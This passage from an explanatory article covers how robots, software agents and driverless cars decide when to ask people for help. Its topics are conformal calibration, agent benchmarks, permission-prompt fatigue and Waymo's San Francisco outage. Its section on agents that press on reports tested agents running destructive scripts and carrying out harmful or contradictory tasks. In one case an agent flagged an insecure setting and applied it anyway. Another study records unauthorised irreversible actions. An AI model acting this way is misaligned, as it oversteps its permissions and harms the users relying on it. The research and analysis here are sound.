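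Suppose there are 400 such calibration cases and the designer allows 15% errors. Each case's score is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right option, so a probability of 0.7 gives a score of 0.3. The designer sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the 341st, because (400 + 1) × 0.85 = 340.85, which rounds up to 341. If that score is 0.92, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.08. It will ask if the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.40, but not if it gives them 0.95 and 0.03.

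If a new case comes from the same source as the other 400, its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined order. The chance that it is among the first 341 is 341/401, or just over 85%, and if it is, the right option is on the robot's list. The robot then either carries out that option or offers it to the person, who picks it. This holds however accurate the model is, but a worse model leads to a lower threshold, longer lists and more questions.

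The 85% is an average over all the calibration sets the designer might have collected. With 400 cases, there is about a 1% chance of getting a set whose threshold keeps the right option less than 81% of the time. Ren and colleagues wanted to be 99% sure of reaching their target with the set they had, so for a target of 85%, their formula moves the threshold from the 341st score to the 357th.

Tasks with several steps need another change, because a robot with an independent 85% chance of getting each of five steps right would complete all five only 44% of the time. KnowNo therefore treats a whole task as one calibration case and scores it by the step where the model gave the right option the lowest probability.

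### What the robots did

Ren and colleagues ran these experiments in 2023 with PaLM 2, a Google language model that is now several generations old. In one, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences but was given only some of those preferences. In another, a mobile robot worked in an office kitchen with instructions that were often ambiguous. They compared KnowNo with a simpler rule that adds options, most probable first, until their combined probability reaches a threshold. They adjusted the threshold so that both methods planned equally well.

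| | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food: KnowNo (target 75%) | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting food: simpler rule | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting food: never asks | 41% | 38% | 0 |
| Kitchen: KnowNo (target 85%) | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen: simpler rule | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen: never asks | 62% | 51% | 0 |

KnowNo met its targets for planning and asked for help less than the simpler rule did, but it still asked often. In the sorting experiment, it asked at least once in 92% of trials, although each involved only three items. The researchers had built ambiguity into the instructions, so a robot with clearer instructions would have less to ask about.

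In the kitchen, the robot had the right plan 87% of the time but finished only 76% of its tasks. The guarantee covers only the choice of action, so the robot can still fail while carrying it out, for example by dropping the bowl. The guarantee also assumes that the robot has an accurate description of the objects in front of it and that the person answers correctly.

When Ren and colleagues replaced PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E, the rate of correct plans stayed at 87% but the help rate rose to 86%, as the proof predicts for a worse model. They didn't run this version on the robot.

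### When new cases don't resemble the old ones

The proof requires the new case to come from the same source as the calibration cases. Suppose 90% of the calibration cases were ordinary and 10% were odd, and the threshold keeps the right option in 90% of ordinary cases but only 40% of odd ones. The overall rate is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 40% = 85%, which is the guaranteed rate. If the robot moves to a house where half the cases are odd, the same threshold keeps the right option in only 65% of cases, and the robot cannot tell that the guarantee no longer applies.

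The robot won't necessarily ask more often in the new house, either. If a china bowl has a thin metal rim that the camera misses, the planner may give "put the bowl in the microwave" a probability of 0.97 and go ahead without asking. Conformal prediction controls how often the model's uncertainty leads to a question, but it can't add uncertainty that is missing from the model's probabilities.

One response is to let the calibration depend on the robot's surroundings. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) does this for predictions of how a robot will move, using camera images to tell different surroundings apart. Its bounds are meant to contain the true motion 90% of the time. A version without the images sometimes fell short of 90% in unfamiliar regions. With the images, calibration data from other environments worked about as well as data from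 the test environment. This is encouraging, but the method relies on unfamiliar ground looking different in the images.

Many newer robots use a *vision-language-action* model, which turns images and instructions directly into movements without writing out a plan. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) tests whether uncertainty scores can identify which cases such a robot should refer to someone else. At first the robot had demonstrations of only three of the ten tasks. It succeeded in 70–88% of attempts at those three and almost always failed at the others. Counting the demonstrations for each task identified the cases to refer at least as well as any uncertainty score did.

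After ten rounds of extra training data, a failed attempt had a higher score than a successful attempt at the same task only 54–61% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. By then the robot had some experience of all the tasks, which is when the scores could in principle have been more useful. They mostly detected tasks that nobody had taught the robot, and its designers already knew which tasks those were.

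### Asking for a different kind of help

KnowNo offers a person a list of plans and assumes that the robot can carry out any of them. If the robot doesn't know how to fit a block into a hole, it gains little from being told which hole to use. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) try to separate not knowing which plan to choose from not knowing how to carry it out.

Their robot generates several possible movements and uses a learned simulator to predict what each would lead to. A model that handles both images and text then describes the predicted results in words, such as "the robot inserts the block into the back right hole". Finally, the system scores these descriptions against the instruction, along with "none of the above", and applies a conformal threshold. The robot's next step depends on what is left:

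- If one movement is left, it carries it out.
- If several options are left, it asks what the person meant.
- If only "none of the above" is left, it asks the person to take control and show it what to do, and it learns from the demonstration.

In ambiguous situations, this method did 30% better than earlier methods that selected movements without calibration. Yuan and colleagues also report that the robot needed less human effort as it learned, because it asked for demonstrations only when a quick answer wouldn't help. Like KnowNo's guarantee, this one requires the calibration tasks to come from the same source as the new ones. It also depends on a simulator, which may predict a neat insertion when the block would really jam.

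The helper can also be a program. In *VLAConf* (2026), a robot with low confidence briefly hands over to a more capable control program, then takes over again. However, *VLAConf* chose which of its 300 test runs should get help by using the confidence scores from each complete run, whereas a robot deciding partway through a task would have only the scores up to that point.

### Three reasons for an agent to stop

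Language-model agents that work through software have some advantages over robots. Chen and colleagues point out in their survey that software can give an agent structured information about the current state and direct feedback on each action. A robot often can't see everything relevant, undo what it has done or confirm that an action worked. Only three of the 64 benchmarks in the survey explicitly test whether a system can check its own results.

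An agent may still need to stop for quite different reasons. Suppose somebody asks an agent to book a flight to London next Friday:

- The instruction may be unclear. If today is Wednesday, "next Friday" could mean either of two dates, and only the traveller knows which.
- A fact may be missing, such as the traveller's passport number. The agent should look in the files it can already use before it bothers anybody.
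- The action may be dangerous. If the only ticket is expensive and can't be refunded, the agent should get permission even though it knows exactly what the traveller wants and has all the details.

A measure of uncertainty may help an agent decide when to ask about an unclear instruction or a missing fact, but an agent can be completely certain about a dangerous action. In that case, a rule like those that runtime monitors enforce is a better way to decide when the agent needs permission than a confidence threshold.

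### Agents that press on

In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) tested how agents behave when they should hesitate. They gave nine models control of a simulated desktop computer and set them 90 tasks. Thirty were ambiguous, thirty looked harmless until the agent opened a file or read a message, and thirty were contradictory or impossible.

In one ambiguous task, the user asks the agent to run a script that tidies a folder. The folder contains two scripts, and one of them deletes every file. The agent could open the scripts and check, but agents often guessed from the names and ran the wrong one.

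Another language model judged the results, and it agreed with human judges about 94% of the time on a sample of 48 runs. The table shows how often agents tried to go ahead when they shouldn't have, and how often they succeeded.

| Type of task | Intended to go ahead | Did it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 74% | 43% |
| Harmful in context | 81% | 53% |
| Contradictory or impossible | 87% | 29% |

The agents completed few of the contradictory tasks, partly because nearly half of those tasks were impossible. Smaller models also did less damage, but Shayegani and colleagues attribute this to incompetence, since these models intended to take bad actions about as often as the others.

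The researchers then told the agents to pause before each step and consider whether to continue. This cut the rate of bad intentions from 63% to 21% for Claude Opus 4 and from 84% to 44% for GPT-4.1. In some of the remaining failures, the agent identified the problem but went ahead anyway. When a user asked o4-mini to protect confidential files by giving everyone full access to them, it noted that this was insecure, recommended a safer setting, and then did what the user had asked.

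These figures don't show how often agents go wrong in ordinary use, because the researchers refined the tasks on several agents until the tasks reliably produced this behaviour. All nine models also date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may well be more careful.

### Measuring doubt over many steps

KnowNo needs the model's probability for each option, but many leading language models don't provide these. An agent may also take dozens of steps, each involving a long message or a piece of code. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) examines whether common measures of uncertainty can predict which of these longer tasks will fail.

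Researchers tested two models on retail and telecoms tasks in τ²-bench, where an agent deals with a simulated customer. They calculated two measures of uncertainty from the probabilities of the words each model wrote, and based a third on the model's stated confidence. They averaged each measure over the whole conversation. The chance that a measure ranked a failed conversation as more uncertain than a successful one ranged from 47% to 69%, and was often close to the 50% expected from guessing.

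Part of the problem is that an average doesn't show what the agent learns along the way. Suppose one agent has an uncertainty of 0.8 about the date of a flight, asks the customer, and then has an uncertainty of 0.2 in each of the next two steps. Another never asks and stays at 0.4 throughout. Both average 0.4, although only the first has resolved its doubt. In the telecoms tasks, uncertainty even fell more sharply towards the end of failed conversations than towards the end of successful ones.

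Uncertainty can also be high when nothing is wrong. If an agent could equally well look up the customer's account or the flight first, it will split its probabilities between two good actions, and a system that asks for help whenever this happens will ask a pointless question. Oh and colleagues know of no reliable way to distinguish this kind of uncertainty from a lack of knowledge. Progress may be slow because test data is scarce. Of the 44 benchmarks they surveyed, only four assess every turn of a conversation, and the rest give no direct evidence about whether a particular question was worth asking.

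### Learning when to step in

A record of an agent's work shows only what followed from the actions it took, not whether asking a question at the third step would have prevented a mistake at the tenth. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, found this out by copying a simulated environment called ToolSandbox, which can't be done with a real environment such as a kitchen. At each of 1,036 decision points, they made one copy for each type of action available to the agent: asking the user, searching for information, making a change it could undo, or making one it couldn't. They forced the agent to take that type of action for one turn, let it continue as usual, and recorded what happened.

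This produced 3,115 results. The researchers scored each on task success, minus penalties for interaction and for any *critical error*, meaning an irreversible action taken without the required authorisation. They then trained a small language model, the controller, to predict these results and choose the agent's next type of action.

They also compared the controller with fixed policies. Always asking did much worse than always searching for information, and the only policy that did worse than always asking was always making irreversible changes. This fits the earlier argument about the value of asking, because an agent can find many of the facts it lacks without troubling the user.

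The controller chose better actions than the fixed habits when the researchers scored single decisions. But when it stayed in charge, it overrode the agent at 93% of decision points and the overall score fell by 0.07. The researchers then added a rule that returns control to the agent for the rest of the task once the controller has chosen the same type of action three times in a row. With this rule, the controller stepped in at 23% of decision points and the score rose by 0.034. In a separate comparison, the agent with this controller scored about 0.45, while two existing decision rules, which the researchers had adapted and which stepped in every time, scored about 0.30.

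The controller raised average scores for all three sizes of agent, by between 0.02 and 0.06, on 89 groups of tasks that were new to it. For two of the sizes, the gain was small enough that the choice of tasks could explain it. The experiments also didn't establish that the controller's choice of when to step in caused the gains, because stepping in about as often on a fixed schedule might have worked as well.

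Critical errors became more common in every test of the improved system for which Liu and colleagues report them, so they describe their result as one about competence rather than safety. The scoring may partly explain the increase. In the settings they list for one set of training runs, the penalty for a critical error equals the reward for completing a task, so an agent that finishes a job by making an unauthorised, irreversible change scores no worse than one that fails harmlessly. A designer who cares more about such errors would need to penalise them much more heavily.

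Asking a question also doesn't stop an agent from doing something dangerous later. It might ask for the date of a flight, for example, and then buy the ticket without permission. Critical errors occurred in 4.3% of the runs that began with a forced question and 3.7% of those that began with an irreversible change. The two groups aren't directly comparable, since irreversible changes were possible at only about a fifth of the decision points.

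All the agents in this study and the two before it worked in simulations, so the results don't show how often agents in everyday use ask for help, or how often they should.

### Training without constant interruption

Training can reduce how often a robot asks for help. *CoFineLLM* (2025) adjusts a robot's language model so that conformal prediction leaves fewer options on its list. In experiments, the robot asked for help less often than with other training methods. Designers can recalibrate the threshold after training, so fewer questions needn't mean a weaker guarantee. However, the guarantee still covers only cases like those used for calibration.

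Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained a robot that explores tunnels while a person supervises from a distance. They used records of 134 simulated missions to teach it to predict how much progress it would make alone and how much it would make after the person stepped in. A simpler robot might call for help whenever it has moved less than 4 cm in 12 seconds, even if it is about to free itself or the person cannot do anything useful.

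The robot earned rewards for exploring new ground and for requests that led to progress. A successful request earned 6 to 11 points, while an unnecessary one lost 1 point. These values largely determine how readily the robot asks, and a designer could change them if the robot's supervisor were busier.

The researchers then tested the robot with real people, each of whom supervised three missions under different rules for requesting help. The trained robot explored more efficiently than one following the simple rule and made fewer unnecessary requests. It helped novices without making experts perform worse.

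A robot can learn to interrupt people less, at least on missions like those it trained on. But Jiang and colleagues define success by the area explored, which teaches the robot to ask for help when it is stuck. A robot driving steadily towards a weak section of floor is making good progress by that measure, so it won't have learned to ask for help there unless its training included floors that collapsed.

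## The people who answer

The theorems about asking for help assume a mentor who always replies, and KnowNo's guarantee assumes a person who replies correctly. A real helper has to be available, understand the situation and answer in time. How hard this is depends on the helper's role. A driver who must take over has a few seconds to start driving. A driverless car advised by a remote worker keeps control and often stands still until the advice comes. A software agent whose user must approve or refuse its next action can usually wait all day for the answer.

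### Drivers who must take over

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, put 26 people in a motorway simulator at 70 mph and asked them to take back control when nothing was wrong and there was no deadline. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, enough time for a real car to travel 60 to 800 metres. Drivers who had been reading were slower, and their times varied more.

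*Determinants of Take-Over Time From Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take over. They were faster in urgent situations and slower when holding a phone or other device. Designers can't use that average as a deadline, because many drivers would miss it. Studies also usually stop timing when the driver first brakes or steers, and a driver can brake promptly without yet knowing what is wrong.

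The operator in Tempe, by contrast, was supposed to watch the road the whole time, because the design did not guarantee her a warning. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Better automation makes this worse, because the operator sees fewer failures and gets less practice at dealing with them.

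### Approving an agent's actions

A user who approves a software agent's actions has enough time to decide, but the requests come often and nearly all of them should be approved. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission requests. Most of these requests may well be harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

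People get used to approving harmless requests and may stop reading them. Suppose an agent asks 50 times a day and one request in a thousand is dangerous. The user meets a dangerous request about once every 20 days, after roughly a thousand harmless ones that looked much the same. If by then the user reads only one request in ten and approves the rest unread, nine out of ten dangerous actions will go through with a person's approval.

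One remedy is for the agent to ask less often. In *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), Anthropic reported that confining the agent to permitted files and network addresses cut requests by 84% in the company's own use. That would reduce 50 requests a day to eight, few enough that a person might read them. But the 84% figure comes from the company that sells the product, and it doesn't measure how many dangerous requests users catch.

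### Remote advice for driverless cars

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. They answer specific questions sent by the cars rather than watching them continuously, and a car's software can use or reject their advice. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half of the agents work in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in the Philippines.

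Waymo adds in a letter, quoted in *Waymo denies using remote drivers after Senate testimony goes viral*, that its cars may ask for help even when they could confidently proceed, and that the exchanges "typically last only seconds". If all 3,000 cars were on the road, 70 agents could give each car at most 84 seconds of attention an hour, enough for four questions if each answer took 20 seconds.

Outsiders can't tell whether this is generous or tight, because they don't know how often the cars ask for help. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that the senator's staff asked seven companies, including Waymo and Tesla, how often this happens, and all seven refused to answer.

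### The power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the state's Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. A car that asks for confirmation at a dark traffic light waits until an agent answers.

By Waymo's account, this worked for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stood at dark intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Over the 11 hours, it logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo says the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

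*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. A stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. The first crew to reach the substation also had to move a Waymo car, at about 2:20 p.m. This seems to conflict with Waymo's description of an untroubled afternoon, although the city doesn't say why that car had stopped.

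Dispatchers at the emergency call centre rang Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers were already handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) describes how the mayor ended up texting the locations of stranded cars to Waymo's chief executive. So dispatchers and firefighters were among the people who answered for Waymo's cars that evening, although they had other work to do and nobody had counted them as staff.

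Waymo's Sam Cooper later told a city hearing that the company "did not perform well", according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety quoted by Fortune (2025), saw an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Operations and software are hard to separate here, because the software's rule about waiting made the cars depend on the company's operations.

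### Why the questions arrive together

Suppose 1,000 cars each ask one question an hour, and an answer takes a minute. That is 1,000 minutes of work an hour, enough to keep about 17 people busy. If the cars ask independently of one another, the number of open questions will stay fairly close to 17, and 30 people will almost always be enough.

Now suppose something makes every car ask every five minutes. Each car drives for four minutes and then needs a minute of somebody's time. The work rises to 12,000 minutes an hour, which takes 200 people. But if this lasts only one hour, the average for the whole day is still about 24 people.

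A company with 25 people on duty would therefore have enough staff for average demand but far too few for that hour. They could give 25 answers a minute, so each car would get one answer every 40 minutes and spend 35 of those minutes waiting. Within 15 minutes, nearly 900 of the 1,000 cars would be stopped. The queue would then stop growing, but only because so few cars would still be moving and able to ask.

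Waymo's figures don't show the peak either. The 1,593 stops average about two per car over 11 hours, but Waymo hasn't published how many requests arrived in the worst hour or how many agents were on duty. If all 70 agents of February 2026 had dealt only with those 829 cars and taken a minute per answer, each car could have had an answer about every 12 minutes.

Everyday questions, such as how to pass a badly parked van, come up in different places at different times. An event that the designers didn't foresee is more likely to produce many questions at once, because every car runs the same software and lacks the same information. A better detector of unfamiliar situations wouldn't help here, since it would raise the alarm in all the cars together.

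Such an event can also limit how many requests people can answer. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic lights, and Waymo's own facilities lost power. Strange situations may also take longer to explain. If each answer in the example took two minutes instead of one, the company would need 333 people rather than 200.

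### What a car should do while it waits

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith argues that a car's behaviour while it waits should affect how we classify it. Under the car industry's standard, a level 3 vehicle needs a person to fall back on and a level 4 vehicle doesn't. Smith would accept a car as level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a suitable place to stop. A car that simply pauses in a traffic lane, where a human driver wouldn't, is arguably level 3.

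*Remote Back Seat Operators* reports that several companies design their cars to pull over if they can't reach an agent in time. It argues that this design assumes the car can find a safe place without help. It also raises concerns about transmission delays, which are about a quarter of a second each way for Waymo's overseas agents. A car at 25 mph travels less than three metres in that time. In San Francisco, the serious delay was the wait in the queue for an agent, which lasted minutes.

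Designers could give each question a default answer, which the car would use if nobody replied within a set time. At a dark traffic light, the default might be to treat the junction as a four-way stop, as the cars already do when they don't ask. For a school bus, the default would have to be to stay put. A default of "go" is acceptable only where the car's own judgement would have been good enough without asking, but Waymo says this is true of some of its questions.

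Cars can also ask earlier. A car travelling at 25 mph that sends its question 200 metres before a dark junction allows 18 seconds for the answer, which is enough on a normal day. If no answer comes, the car may still be able to park at the kerb or turn into a side street instead of stopping in the junction. Waiting is easier for a software agent, because it can usually continue with reversible steps while it waits for permission to take an irreversible one.

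### When the helper is wrong

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped near a school bus and asked an agent, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No". The NTSB found that the car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still extended. Nobody was hurt, and five other vehicles also passed the bus.

The agent got a short yes-or-no question wrong, so people don't necessarily answer a question correctly just because they can answer it quickly. *Remote Back Seat Operators* raises the possibility that the agent had no US driving licence or was looking at an outdated picture. The NTSB places the agent in Michigan, so Waymo's use of overseas staff can't explain this mistake.

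All seven companies told the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. To do that, a car has to treat an answer as evidence rather than as an order. Suppose the car thinks it 90% likely that the bus's signals are active, and agents get such questions wrong 5% of the time. By Bayes' rule, after a "No" the probability is still

(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32.

A car that took this into account would stay where it was and perhaps ask a second agent. Even if the car had started at 50%, there would still be a 5% chance after the agent's answer that it was about to pass a bus with children getting off. The calculation also assumes that the agent's mistakes are unrelated to the car's, but an agent who sees only the images from the car's cameras may well miss the same things.

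A car that can overrule a mistaken helper can also overrule one who is right. Smith speculates that in San Francisco the agents may have been able to reach the cars, but that the cars' software rejected all their suggestions. Waymo's account doesn't mention this. Cars can't always be right to overrule, so designers have to decide which decisions to leave to the car and which to the person. The car has better information about distances and speeds, while the person is more likely to know that the power is out or what an officer's gesture means.

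### Fewer questions, more helpers or fewer cars

After the power cut, Waymo said its confirmation rules dated from its early deployment and that it was changing them to suit a larger fleet. It can now mark a whole region as blacked out, so cars there request confirmation less often. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals also triggers an internal alert. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, Waymo told the city hearing in March that it had set up a triage system for operational problems and given its hotline staff more training.

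Marking a region is a good use of a person's time because one judgement replaces hundreds of separate answers, but one wrong judgement also reaches every car in the region. Marking a region also deals with power cuts, a problem Waymo has already faced. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) describes dozens of cars stranded in traffic after the Independence Day fireworks, some of which ran out of power and needed towing. Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that Waymo paused its service there in November after several cars caused jams because they couldn't get through flooded streets. Neither report attributes the jams to slow answers from agents, but in each case one event stopped many cars at once.

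The state has also intervened. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that the order came in November after encounters with construction zones, which had already led to a recall.

Hiring enough agents for the peak would avoid the queue, but in the example the company would be paying 200 people to do the work of 17 for nearly all of the year. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). A company that works in many cities can share its agents among them, which helps if the emergency affects only one city. Neither plan would work in an earthquake that also cut communications.

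Alternatively, the company could match the number of cars to the number of helpers. In the example, 25 people can look after 125 cars during the bad hour, so the company would have to get the other 875 off the road before the queue formed. Cars still have to drive through the same dark junctions as they withdraw. Waymo suspended its service about an hour after requests surged, and the city received most of its complaints in the two hours after that.

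San Francisco therefore wants the state to require companies to have emergency plans that grow with their fleets and to test those plans in exercises with the city, including some on the road. The city's records suggest that an earlier test would have been useful. On 8 June 2025, six months before the power cut, dispatchers made five calls to Waymo's hotline, totalling 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. That time, too, the problem was solved only after the mayor sent a text message.
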